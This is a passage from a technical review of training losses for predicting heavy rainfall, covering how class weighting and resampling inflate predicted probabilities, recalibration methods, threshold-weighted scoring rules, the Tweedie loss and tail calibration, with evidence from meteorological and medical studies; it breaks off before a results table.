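*Improving prediction of heavy rainfall in the Mediterranean with Neural Networks* compares weighted and unweighted training of a network that estimates the probability that rain will reach a threshold. The network combines weather station observations with forecasts from two Météo-France models, and the data cover 159 stations in south-eastern France from 2016 to 2018. In the comparison of losses, an event is one of the wettest 5% of three-hour periods. The cutoff in this region is only 1.4 mm, so most of these events are not heavy rain in the usual sense.

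The study trains the network with plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy weighted by inverse frequency (*k* = 19), and a loss based on the Peirce score, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The Peirce loss replaces yes-or-no warnings with the network's outputs so that training can improve the score gradually.

| Loss | Typical outputs | Warnings at a cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff with the best Peirce score |
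|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | Mostly below 0.1 | Many misses, very few false alarms | 0.05 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | Spread between 0 and 1 | More hits, many more false alarms | About 0.5 |
| Peirce loss | Nearly all below 0.1 or above 0.9 | More hits, many more false alarms | Almost any |

The study plots the hits and false alarms but doesn't give the counts. At a cutoff of 0.5, plain cross-entropy appears to fail. When the cutoff is lowered to the event frequency, its Peirce score is similar to those of the other two losses, even for events as rare as 0.1%. By this measure, weighting had no advantage over lowering the cutoff.

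An appendix derives the output that minimises each loss. For plain cross-entropy this is the true probability, and for weighted cross-entropy it is given by the formula above with *k* = (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the event frequency. As a check, the appendix plots the weighted network's outputs against the unweighted network's, alongside the curve the formula predicts. The Peirce loss is minimised by an output of 1 when the true probability is at least *s*, and 0 otherwise. The true probability cannot be recovered from this output, because a 6% chance and a 90% chance both become 1.

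The study presents the weighted network's stable Peirce score, which hardly changes for cutoffs between 0.2 and 0.8, as an advantage. This stability is probably just an effect of how weighting rescales probabilities. By the formula with *k* = 19, those cutoffs correspond to true probabilities of 1.3% and 17%, so the weighted scale stretches a narrow range of low probabilities over most of the interval from 0 to 1. A developer can get the same stability by choosing cutoffs for the unweighted network on a logarithmic scale.

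The Peirce score also implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms. Warning whenever the probability exceeds *s* is right for a user who loses (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, a ratio of 19 for the 5% events and 999 for the 0.1% events. The study argues that false alarms harm society much less than misses, but few users would accept a ratio of 999. All the networks' Peirce scores stay above 0.7 even for the rarest events, but a score of 0.7 could come from a hit rate of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 0.15, which would mean 3.4 false alarms per hit for the 5% events and 176 for the 0.1% events.

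The results for the rarest events are also based on few cases. The test set is a random 5% of the days, or about 55 days. It should contain only seven or eight station-days above the 0.1% threshold for 24-hour totals.

### What medical studies found

Much of the evidence on this distortion comes from medicine, where doctors use predicted risks to decide on treatment. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, on the original data and on data balanced to equal numbers of malignant and non-malignant cases. They used three balancing methods: undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial malignant cases at points between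 real ones.

Balancing did not improve discrimination, which stayed at 0.79 to 0.80. At a cutoff of 50%, the unbalanced model found about 30% of the malignant tumours. Lowering its cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant cases in the training data, gave much the same results as balancing. With either method, the models found 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and correctly identified 74% to 78% of benign ones. The balanced models inflated the risks so much that treating everyone with a reported risk above 30% would have been worse than treating nobody.

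Balancing the classes sets *k* to the number of non-events per event, so according to the formula the log odds should be too high by log *k*. The measured overestimates in the table match this prediction. The diabetes figures come from *Tipping the Balance* (Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), which used XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

| Data | Share of events | Predicted overestimate (log *k*) | Measured overestimate |
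|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19.2% | 1.44 | 1.32 to 1.50 |
| Simulated patients | 30% | 0.85 | 0.7 or more |
| Simulated patients | 10% | 2.20 | 2.1 or more |
| Simulated patients | 1% | 4.60 | 4.5 or more |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, random oversampling | 4.0% | 3.18 | 3.27 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling | 4.0% | 3.18 | 3.42 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, SMOTE | 4.0% | 3.18 | 1.81 |

Only the SMOTE result on the diabetes data differs greatly from the prediction. Random oversampling raised the Brier score on those data from 0.027 to 0.162, far worse than the score of about 0.038 from giving every patient a 4% risk. The oversampled model still ranked patients as well as before.

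Koch Andersen and colleagues covered several kinds of model and ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Resampling changed discrimination by 0.01 or less on average and raised the Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080. The one clear exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, with 3.7 million measurements, where undersampling improved a random forest's discrimination from 0.88 to 0.91. But it also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118 and lowered precision averaged over all hit rates from 0.22 to 0.19.

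Other studies also found cases in which resampling helps. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated 18 scenarios. When events made up 2% of the data, every form of resampling improved the discrimination of random forests and support vector machines, another common type of classifier. Resampling lowered the discrimination of XGBoost, and undersampling lowered that of logistic regression. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large benchmark by Kovács, in which SMOTE raised the average discrimination of support vector machines on 104 datasets from 0.857 to 0.900.

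Intharah and colleagues tested strong tree ensembles, class weights and adjusted cutoffs, which that benchmark did not include. With random forests and boosted trees, SMOTE did not improve discrimination, and adjusting the cutoff without resampling gave a better balance of hits and correct negatives. They also found that none of the 71 experimental studies they collected measured calibration, so readers cannot learn from those studies how resampling affects probabilities.

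The medical results are consistent with the earlier argument that emphasizing the rare class improves the ranking mainly when a model has trouble learning that class. They don't show whether a particular rainfall network has that trouble, but they make an unweighted model with a lower cutoff the natural baseline.

### Why some models shift less than the formula predicts

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five tabular datasets and measured their expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each of ten probability ranges, weighted by the number of forecasts in each range.

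| Training | Mean calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Class weights, random oversampling and undersampling all correspond to the same *k*, yet undersampling did far more damage. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, not from rebalancing the loss. A more likely reason is how these trees learn. A random forest with no depth limit keeps splitting until each final group contains only events or only non-events. Giving events extra weight changes nothing in a group that contains only events, but undersampling removes some non-events from the training data, so the forest cannot fit them.

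The same pattern appears in two of the medical studies. In the intensive-care data, random oversampling raised the random forest's Brier score only from 0.016 to 0.017, while undersampling raised it to 0.118. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, random forests often stayed well calibrated after random oversampling, but not in a test on real hospital records. Neural networks for rainfall usually cannot memorise their training data, so their probabilities should shift by about the amount the formula gives.

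Undersampling did the most damage on the one dataset with truly rare events (34 of 2,417 cases), where it raised calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. To test whether the small training set caused this, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random sample of the same size, about 50 cases, and got an error of 0.397. Liu attributes the damage mainly to the loss of data. But the control sample was also balanced, so it had the same shift in event frequency as the undersampled data, and the test cannot separate the two causes. With *k* = 70, the formula alone turns a 1.4% chance into 50%, which is enough to explain an error of this size. A sample of 50 cases at the original frequency would contain less than one event on average, so a control that separates the two causes may not be possible with these data.

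Recalibration reduced the error of the SMOTE models to less than half that of the untreated models. The comparison unfairly favors SMOTE, because Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, and the boosted trees among them were poorly calibrated from the start. Recalibration also required 30% of the training data, and the SMOTE models' discrimination fell from 0.867 to 0.848, slightly below the untreated models' 0.850.

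For boosted trees trained with SMOTE, the formula raised the mean calibration error from 0.090 to 0.096, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what events look like as well as how often they occur, since the formula corrects only the frequency. SMOTE may also have shifted the trees' predictions by less than the full log *k*. On a dataset of incomes, the formula raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082, as expected if it corrected for a bias that was mostly absent. Testing the formula on plain random oversampling, which does not change what events look like, could distinguish the two explanations.

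### Repairing probabilities on held-out data

A developer who doesn't know how far a model has shifted can measure it on data that played no part in training. These data must contain events at their natural frequency, since balanced data would reproduce the distortion. The methods differ in how much they have to estimate:

| Method | What it estimates from held-out data | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
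| Formula | Nothing | Any error other than a shift of log *k* |
| Intercept correction | One shift in the log odds | Forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious |
| Platt scaling on the log odds | A shift and a slope | Errors that do not follow a straight line |
| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function | Errors in ranking |

An intercept correction replaces log *k* with the shift that makes the average forecast equal the observed frequency. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this nearly always removed the average bias. Carriero and colleagues found that it left the slope unchanged, so models whose forecasts were too extreme still made forecasts that were too extreme.

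Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's output and can correct the slope as well. What the developer feeds into it matters. Written in log odds, the inverse formula is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = log[*q*/(1 − *q*)] − log *k*.

The log odds of *p* are a linear function of the log odds of *q*, with slope 1 and intercept −log *k*, so Platt scaling on the log odds can correct the distortion exactly. Many developers apply it to *q* itself instead. Phelps and colleagues prove that this cannot work for a model that has fitted its undersampled data perfectly, because the relation between *q* and the log odds of *p* is curved.

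The error can be large. With *k* = 20, the Platt curve in *q* that is correct at true probabilities of 1% and 10% turns a true 50% into 27%, and it can never give a value above 32% or below 0.5%. The forecasts would look sensible on most days but greatly understate the risk on the most dangerous ones.

Phelps and colleagues also prove that Platt scaling on *q* is correct for models that push their outputs towards 0.5 in one particular way. They recommend fitting a smooth curve to the log odds, because a developer rarely knows whether a model does this. The curve becomes a straight line if the data support one.

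Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher output should never mean a lower probability. It sorts the cases by output and merges neighbours whenever the observed frequency falls. Suppose four groups of 100 forecasts, from the lowest outputs to the highest, contain 1, 4, 3 and 10 events. The method merges the two middle groups and assigns probabilities of 1%, 3.5%, 3.5% and 10%. This flexibility is risky when there are few events, because if the case with the highest output happens to be an event, the method gives that output a probability of 100%.

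The number of held-out events limits how accurately any correction can be estimated. Even an intercept correction has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√*n* with *n* independent events. With 10 events, a 95% interval runs from roughly half the estimated odds to almost double, and with 100 it is about 20% either way. Isotonic regression divides the same events among many ranges of probability, so each estimate rests on fewer of them.

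Rainfall events are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. A storm that passes over 100 stations adds 100 events from a single weather situation. A developer with data from only a few storms should use the formula or an intercept correction, and keep isotonic regression for thresholds that rainfall often exceeds.

### Calibration at several rain thresholds

Users of rain forecasts often need probabilities for more than one threshold, and averages such as Liu's can hide errors at the rarer ones. Suppose 9,900 forecasts give a 1% chance and the event follows 1% of them, while 100 forecasts give a 60% chance and the event follows only 30% of them. The expected calibration error is only 0.003, because 99% of the forecasts are accurate. But anyone who acts on the 60% forecasts gets 2.3 false alarms per hit, compared with 0.7 if the event followed 60% of them.

 

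Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025), in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, propose a measure that gives the rare high forecasts more influence. Their network divides rain rates into 12 classes, from 0.2 mm per hour to more than 10, and gives a probability for each. Adding up the classes above a threshold gives the probability of exceeding it. For each of *J* thresholds, they sort these probabilities into *B* = 20 equal ranges and compute

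ETCE = (1/*JB*) Σ |*o* − *c*|,

where *c* is the average forecast in a range, *o* is the observed frequency, and the sum covers all ranges and thresholds. They call this the expected thresholded calibration error. Every range counts equally, so the many dry forecasts cannot dominate. In the example above, the only gap, 0.30, is divided by 20, which gives an error of 0.015 instead of 0.003. The drawback is that a range with a handful of forecasts counts as much as one with millions, which makes the measure noisy for rare events.

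The untreated network was overconfident, with an error of 0.079. Temperature scaling, a common remedy that divides all the network's raw scores by one number, left the error almost unchanged at 0.080. Selective scaling reduced it to 0.060. It trains a small second network to recognise forecasts whose most likely rain class is probably wrong, then makes only those less confident. Forecast skill at 1 mm per hour hardly changed.

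Temperature scaling would also fail to undo a weight on events. For a yes-or-no event, it multiplies the log odds by a constant, but undoing the weight requires subtracting a constant from them. With a weight of *k* = 20, a true probability of 5% becomes a forecast of 51%, and temperature scaling cannot bring that below 50%.

These results provide little evidence about the heaviest rain, because Kurki and colleagues average the error over all thresholds and their detailed charts stop at 2 mm per hour. Their measure also covers only how often rain exceeds each threshold, whereas tail calibration includes how far rain exceeds it. They had far more data than most developers of heavy-rain warnings, with 110,000 radar samples to train the second network, 1,000 to choose the temperature and 47,000 for testing.

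Selective scaling has one advantage over correcting each threshold separately: it rescales all the rain classes together, which keeps the probabilities in order. Separate corrections are each fitted to a different small set of events, so they can give the 20 mm threshold a higher probability of being exceeded than the 10 mm threshold, which is impossible.

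## Stressing heavy rain without rewarding exaggeration

Some training losses stress heavy rain without changing the best forecast, so developers don't have to correct inflated probabilities afterward. These losses put the extra weight on the rainfall thresholds inside a score rather than on the days when heavy rain fell.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A scoring rule for probability forecasts is proper if stating the true distribution gives the best expected score. The CRPS is proper. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability of at most *z* mm of rain and *y* the amount that falls. Then

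CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the rain stays at or below *z* and 0 if it exceeds *z*. For each *z*, the squared term is the Brier score for rain above *z*, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds.

Multiplying the whole score by a weight *w*(*y*) makes it improper. The argument behind Gneiting's theorem applies to whole distributions too, so the best forecast becomes the weighted distribution *g*, which exaggerates the chance of heavy rain. On the example day with the Hong Kong weights, the true distribution, with its 2% chance of 50 mm, has an expected weighted CRPS of 34.5, where lower is better. Forecasting *g* instead, with a 26% chance of 50 mm, lowers the expected score by about a third, to 23.2.

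The threshold-weighted CRPS moves the weight inside the integral:

twCRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² *w*(*z*) d*z*.

The weight now depends on the threshold *z* and is the same on wet and dry days. The true probability gives the best expected Brier score at every threshold, so no false distribution can have a better expected sum of these scores if the weights are non-negative. If the weight is 1 from 20 mm upwards and 0 below, the expected score on the example day is 0.59 for the true distribution and 2.33 for the exaggerated one.

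For an ensemble with this kind of weight, the calculation is simple. Every forecast and observation below the threshold *t* is replaced by *t*, and the ordinary CRPS formula does the rest. With *v*(*z*) = max(*z*, *t*) and *N* members *x*₁ to *x*ₙ,

twCRPS = (1/*N*) Σ|*v*(*x*ᵢ) − *v*(*y*)| − (1/2*N*²) ΣΣ|*v*(*x*ᵢ) − *v*(*x*ⱼ)|.

A 50-member ensemble that matches the true probabilities for the example day has 45 members at 0 mm, four at 10 mm and one at 50 mm. An exaggerated ensemble might have 13 members at 50 mm. With *t* = 20 mm, the exaggerated ensemble scores 12.4 better on the one day in fifty when 50 mm falls, but 2.0 worse on each of the other 49 days. Loveday and Hertneky also describe a "fair" version of the score that corrects for the number of ensemble members.

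*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses the same calculation to evaluate 20-member radar nowcasts, with a threshold of 10 dBZ. Radar values go down to −32.5 dBZ where there is no echo, and without the threshold, differences among these rainless values would dominate the score.

Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, weighted the outcome anyway when they corrected the UK Met Office's ensemble forecasts of wind speed two days ahead at 124 stations. They used ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which turns the mean and spread of an ensemble into a probability distribution with a fixed shape. They multiplied the CRPS by a weight that rises exponentially with the observed wind and levels off at the 90th percentile.

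On test cases with wind above the 90th percentile, the CRPS was 26.3% better than with ordinary training. But over all test cases, the Brier score for exceeding that threshold was 18% worse, because the model forecast strong wind far too often. This problem did not show up in the model's own training loss, which was 9.5% lower on the test data. When Wessel and colleagues trained with the threshold-weighted CRPS instead, forecasts of extremes improved, but forecasts of ordinary wind became somewhat worse.

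An outcome-weighted score can also be repaired. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, start from the logarithmic score, −log *p*(*y*), where *p* is the forecast density. With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best-scoring forecast puts all its probability above the threshold. To fix this, they first score only the shape of the forecast within the region of interest, by rescaling the weighted density so that it adds up to 1. This makes the score proper, but the score no longer depends on how much probability the forecast gives the region. For example, if the region includes every rainy outcome, a forecast of 8% for 10 mm and 2% for 50 mm scores the same as one of 80% and 20%. They therefore add a proper score for the forecast probability that the outcome falls in the region.

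The threshold-weighted CRPS needs neither step. Holzmann and Klar prove that, with a single lower threshold, it evaluates both the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold and the forecast distribution above it.

### Splitting squared error

Many rainfall models forecast a single amount, so they can't use these scores. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, gives an equivalent for them. It rests on a way of writing squared error as a sum over thresholds *t* between the forecast *x* and the observation *y*:

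(*x* − *y*)² = 2 ∫ₓʸ (*y* − *t*) d*t*.

Each *t* can stand for an investor who is offered something at price *t* and buys it if the forecast exceeds *t*. If it turns out to be worth *y* and the decision was wrong, the investor's regret is the distance between *y* and *t*. Squared error adds up this regret with equal weight on all thresholds, and the mean is the best forecast for every investor.

Splitting the integral at an amount *a* gives a lower part *S*₁ and an upper part *S*₂ that add up to squared error. The upper part is:

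| Forecast *x* | Observation *y* | *S*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Below *a* | Below *a* | 0 |
| Below *a* | At least *a* | (*y* − *a*)² |
| At least *a* | At least *a* | (*x* − *y*)² |
| At least *a* | Below *a* | (*x* − *y*)² − (*a* − *y*)² |

The last row counts false alarms, which a score restricted to days with heavy rain would leave out. Taggart proves that the mean minimises the expected value of each part. A developer can therefore multiply the upper part by any positive number, and the best forecast is still the mean. The next table shows this for the example day, with *a* = 20 mm and a factor of 30, and compares the result with squared error under the Hong Kong weights.

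| Forecast | *S*₁ | *S*₂ | *S*₁ + 30 × *S*₂ | Squared error with outcome weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 40.0 | 18 | 580 | 1,580 |
| 1.8 mm | 36.8 | 18 | 577 | 1,451 |
| 10 mm | 104.0 | 18 | 644 | 1,050 |
| 16.5 mm | 253.5 | 18 | 793 | 952 |
| 50 mm | 368.0 | 2,010 | 60,668 | 3,530 |

The best forecast remains 1.8 mm when the weight is on the upper part of the split score, but moves to 16.5 mm when the weights are on the outcome. Training on the split score will therefore not make a model that has already learned the mean issue more warnings. To get more warnings, the developer has to either lower the warning cutoff or have the model forecast probabilities.

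The upper part is also the same for every forecast below 20 mm, so it cannot train the model to raise those forecasts. For a threshold weight *w*(*t*), the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast is 2*w*(*x*)(*x* − *y*), so the weight depends on the amount forecast, not on the rain that fell. If the model forecasts 1.8 mm and 50 mm falls, the derivative of the upper part is zero. Mean forecasts of local downpours are often far below the warning threshold, so the extra weight has to start at a much lower amount. Alternatively, the developer can use a smooth weight that is never zero, such as Taggart's example, ½ + arctan(*t* − *a*)/π.

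The method can help a model that is too limited to fit every range well. Taggart simulates 10,000 cases with two forecasting systems. System A has small errors below 10 and large ones above, while System B's errors have the same spread everywhere.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |
| Lower part + 2 × upper part | 7.67 | 5.37 |

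The two systems have almost the same squared error. Doubling the upper part gives System B a clearly better score. Training on that score would therefore steer a model that can only behave like one of the two towards B, because B is more accurate at high values, not because its forecasts are higher.

No rule for selecting test cases gives the same protection. Taggart imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only on cases where either forecast or the observation reaches 20 mm. On the example day, if the rival system forecasts less than 20 mm, a team that wants to win should forecast 19.9 mm instead of 1.8 mm. The case will count only if 50 mm falls, and 19.9 is closer to 50. The split score uses every case, so the team gains nothing by raising its forecast this way.

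Taggart splits the quantile loss in the same way, which suits the engineer reserving storage for runoff. On the example day, the best forecast at the 95% level stays at 10 mm no matter how much weight the upper part gets. The split is also useful for evaluation, as in a comparison cited by Loveday and Hertneky, where a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists forecast temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

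### Why the Tweedie loss found more heavy rain

The Tweedie deviance, which Hunt proposes for training rainfall models, is also a threshold-weighted squared error. Hunt derives it from the Tweedie distribution, which describes rain as a random number of showers of random size. This gives a lump of probability at zero and a long tail of larger amounts, with a variance proportional to the mean raised to a power *p* between 1 and 2. The deviance is

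*d*(*x*, *y*) = 2 ∫ₓʸ (*y* − *t*) *t*⁻ᵖ d*t*.

The weight *t*⁻ᵖ falls as the threshold rises. With *p* = 1.5, a threshold of 50 mm counts about 1/350 as much as one of 1 mm. If a model forecasts 1.8 mm on every example day, the days with 50 mm account for 85% of its squared error but only 26% of its Tweedie deviance. Hunt argues that squared error penalises misses of rare heavy rain too little, but the deviance gives them even less influence.

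Even so, the Tweedie loss found more heavy rain in one of Hunt's experiments. A diffusion model turned coarse maps of hourly rain around Beijing into finer ones, with ERA5 as the truth. Hunt trained it once with root-mean-square error and once with the Tweedie deviance, then tested both versions on August 2018:

| | Root-mean-square error | Tweedie deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate at the 99th percentile | 0.504 | 0.602 |
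| Mean absolute error where it rained (mm per hour) | 0.415 | 0.410 |
| Share of dry cells forecast dry | 0.961 | 0.960 |

Only the difference in hit rate was statistically significant. Hunt attributes it to the loss representing the upper tail better, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula, and several other explanations are possible.

The Tweedie version may simply forecast heavy amounts more often. Hunt gives no false alarm ratio or frequency bias, so the table can't rule this out. The two versions produced nearly identical distributions of rainfall amounts overall, but this is weak evidence against that possibility because the additional hits make up only about 0.1% of all grid values, too few to show up in such a comparison.

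The baseline may also have been unusually dry. Developers commonly take the root of the mean squared error for each training batch, which divides the batch's gradient by its error, so batches with large storms count for less. In the extreme case of one value per batch, the loss becomes absolute error, which is minimized by forecasting the median. Hunt's batches contain 32 maps of 2,500 cells each, so the effect would be much weaker, but it would still reduce the weight given to heavy rain. Training the baseline on squared error without the root would test this explanation.

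A third possibility is that the Tweedie loss made the network easier to train. An error counts less when the forecast is high, so a few intense storms cause smaller jumps during training. The deviance also penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high. With *p* = 1.5, the deviance is 98 when the forecast is 1.8 mm and 50 mm falls, but 19 when the forecast is 50 mm and 1.8 mm falls. Squared error is 2,323 in both cases. The best forecast is still the mean, but this asymmetry could affect the mistakes of a network that has not reached the mean. Chance may also have contributed, because the test covers one month and two trained models.

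Hunt's second experiment fits the formula better. In nowcasts of half-hourly rain around Kolkata, the Tweedie loss reduced the mean absolute error on wet cells by 2% for the next half hour and by 16% two hours ahead. At two hours, it also raised the share of dry cells correctly forecast as dry from 0.701 to 0.791. In the heaviest of the three storms Hunt shows, the two losses did about equally well.

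Developers can also combine the Tweedie loss with a second task. *MZ-Rain* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) forecasts rain at six sites up to six hours ahead, using a network with a second output that classifies periods as wet or dry. This output helps train the network but isn't used to calculate the forecast amount, so the mean is still the best forecast.

### Calibrating the tail

A proper score rewards calibrated forecasts, but a model trained on one can still be badly calibrated for extremes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to address this during training.

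The usual check of overall calibration uses *F*(*Y*), the probability that the forecast gave to rainfall at or below the observed amount. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of these values lie below 0.1, half lie below 0.5, and so on. But most cases are ordinary weather, so large errors in the tail barely change these proportions.

Tail calibration at a threshold *t* has two conditions. The first concerns how often the threshold is exceeded. The average forecast probability of exceeding it must equal the observed frequency:

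P(*Y* > *t*) = E[1 − *F*(*t*)].

The second concerns the amounts above the threshold. The forecast distribution of those amounts is

*F*ₜ(*x*) = [*F*(*x*) − *F*(*t*)] ÷ [1 − *F*(*t*)],

and the values *F*ₜ(*Y*) on days when *Y* exceeds *t* must be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Wessel and colleagues turn both conditions into one penalty. Let *n* be the number of exceedances and *O* the ratio of *n* to the sum of all the forecast exceedance probabilities. Let *z*₍₁₎ to *z*₍ₙ₎ be the values of *F*ₜ(*Y*) on the days with an exceedance, sorted from smallest to largest. The penalty is

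(1/*n*) Σ |*O* × *z*₍ᵢ₎ − *i*/*n*|.

Suppose the forecasts imply four exceedances and five occur, so *O* = 1.25. If the five sorted values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the amounts are perfectly calibrated and the penalty of 0.15 comes entirely from forecasting the event too rarely.

They train on the CRPS plus γ times either this tail penalty or the threshold-weighted CRPS. Adding the weighted CRPS is the same as using a threshold weight of 1 below *t* and 1 + γ above it. If the weight below *t* were zero, very different forecasts of ordinary weather could have the same score, and training would not favor the right one. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) likewise keeps some weight on low wind speeds and tunes the amount.

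The experiment again used wind at the 124 UK stations, this time three days ahead. Three kinds of model were trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested on the following 15 months. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile. EMOS gives a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at zero, whose centre and spread depend linearly on the inputs. A distributional regression network uses the same curve but sets its centre and spread with a neural network. A conditional generative model turns random noise into possible wind speeds and isn't restricted to a particular curve.

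The table gives the change from training on the CRPS alone, with γ = 5. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Added to the loss | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% | −1.2% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% | −0.7% |
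| Regression network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% | −2.0% |
| Generative model | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% | +0.4% |

The 187% is a small absolute change, because EMOS was well calibrated overall to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, the weighted CRPS looks like the better choice. It removed almost half of the tail miscalibration in every model and worsened CRPS by at most 0.2%. It is also easier to use, because it is an average over single cases. The tail penalty depends on all the exceedances together, and a small training batch contains too few of them for a stable estimate.

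The weighted CRPS improved by less than half a percent. The models' probabilities for strong wind became more trustworthy, but there is little sign that the models got better at predicting which days would be windy. The size of these gains may not carry over from wind to rain, which has many zeros and a longer tail.

Wessel and colleagues trained each neural model 100 times with different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely, so a developer who chooses among them by CRPS is choosing tail calibration more or less at random. Both additions to the loss greatly reduced this variation. They helped most where the original version's tail calibration was worst, but sometimes made it slightly worse where it was already good. This partly explains why the tail penalty's average gain in the regression network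 was small.

Both conditions of tail calibration are necessary. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the amounts above the threshold, the neural models shifted much of their probability above it. The amounts became better calibrated, but the models forecast strong wind far too often, and their CRPS and overall calibration became much worse. Holzmann and Klar correct this weakness by adding a score for the probability of the event.

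### Why a perfect model would show no trade-off

If a model can represent the true distribution for every set of inputs, that distribution minimizes both the expected CRPS and the expected threshold-weighted CRPS. Given enough data, it also makes the tail penalty zero. The same parameters then minimize every part of the loss, so changing γ makes no difference. The trade-off appears only when no parameters give the true distribution for every set of inputs.

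Suppose a crude model of the example day can forecast only two outcomes, 0 mm and 50 mm. It has to use a single probability *q* for exceeding any amount in between, although the true probability is 10% below 10 mm and 2% from there up to 50 mm. Each loss leads to a different compromise:

| Loss | Best *q* |
|---|---|
| CRPS | 3.6% |
| CRPS with six times the weight on thresholds from 20 mm | 2.4% |
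| CRPS multiplied by the Hong Kong outcome weights | 33% |

The threshold weight moves *q* closer to 2%, the correct chance for heavy rain, and further from 10%, the correct chance for light rain. In this example, it lowers the forecast chance of 50 mm. The outcome weights raise the same model's *q* to 33%, which is too high for every threshold. A model that can forecast both 10% and 2% would do so with or without the threshold weight.

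EMOS had the opposite error in its tail when trained on the CRPS, forecasting too little strong wind. Adding the tail penalty made its distributions slightly too wide overall. A truncated normal curve has only a centre and a spread to adjust, so widening it to fit the tail also changes the middle.

A simulation by Wessel and colleagues shows how overall calibration can conflict with calibration in the tail. They mix two flawed forecasts, one calibrated only overall and the other only in the tail. The mixture with the best logarithmic score gives the first forecast a share of 72% and is calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As the penalty weight γ increases, penalizing overall miscalibration moves that share towards 100%, while penalizing tail miscalibration moves it towards zero. No mixture achieves both kinds of calibration because none matches the true distribution.

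More flexible models can have the same problem. The generative model can produce almost any distribution, yet all 100 versions trained on the CRPS were miscalibrated in the tail. With 21 months of training data and a threshold that only one observation in forty exceeds, a model may fail to learn the right distribution even if it can represent it.

### Learning the whole distribution or only the event

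A developer who needs the probability of one event could ignore rainfall amounts and train on a yes-or-no outcome. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, compare this direct approach with learning the full distribution and calculating the probability from it. They find that learning the full distribution works better, and its advantage grows as events get rarer.

A yes-or-no outcome discards information about how much rain fell. If the event occurs in 0.4% of hours, a model trained directly on that outcome has about 40 events to learn from in 10,000 hours, and an hour just short of the threshold counts the same as a dry one. A model of the full distribution learns from the amount in every hour, including how moderate rain responds to humidity or wind.

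Baggio and Muzy work this out for a simple case in which the outcome is a predictable signal plus noise, both following bell curves, and the size of the noise is known. The ratio of the full-distribution probabilities' squared error to that of the direct ones shrinks in proportion to *p* log(1/*p*), where *p* is the event's frequency. It falls almost sixfold as the frequency drops from 4% to 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right family of distributions.

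They then test both approaches on MeteoNet, Météo-France's open dataset for south-eastern France from 2016 to 2018. The forecasts cover one to six hours ahead and combine station observations with two physical models. Both approaches use the same inputs and the same network up to the final layer. The direct version trains a separate network for each threshold on cross-entropy. The full-distribution version trains one network on the likelihood of the observed amounts. For rain, its distribution combines a probability of no rain with a skewed curve, the lognormal, for positive amounts. The results for hourly rain at 268 stations were:

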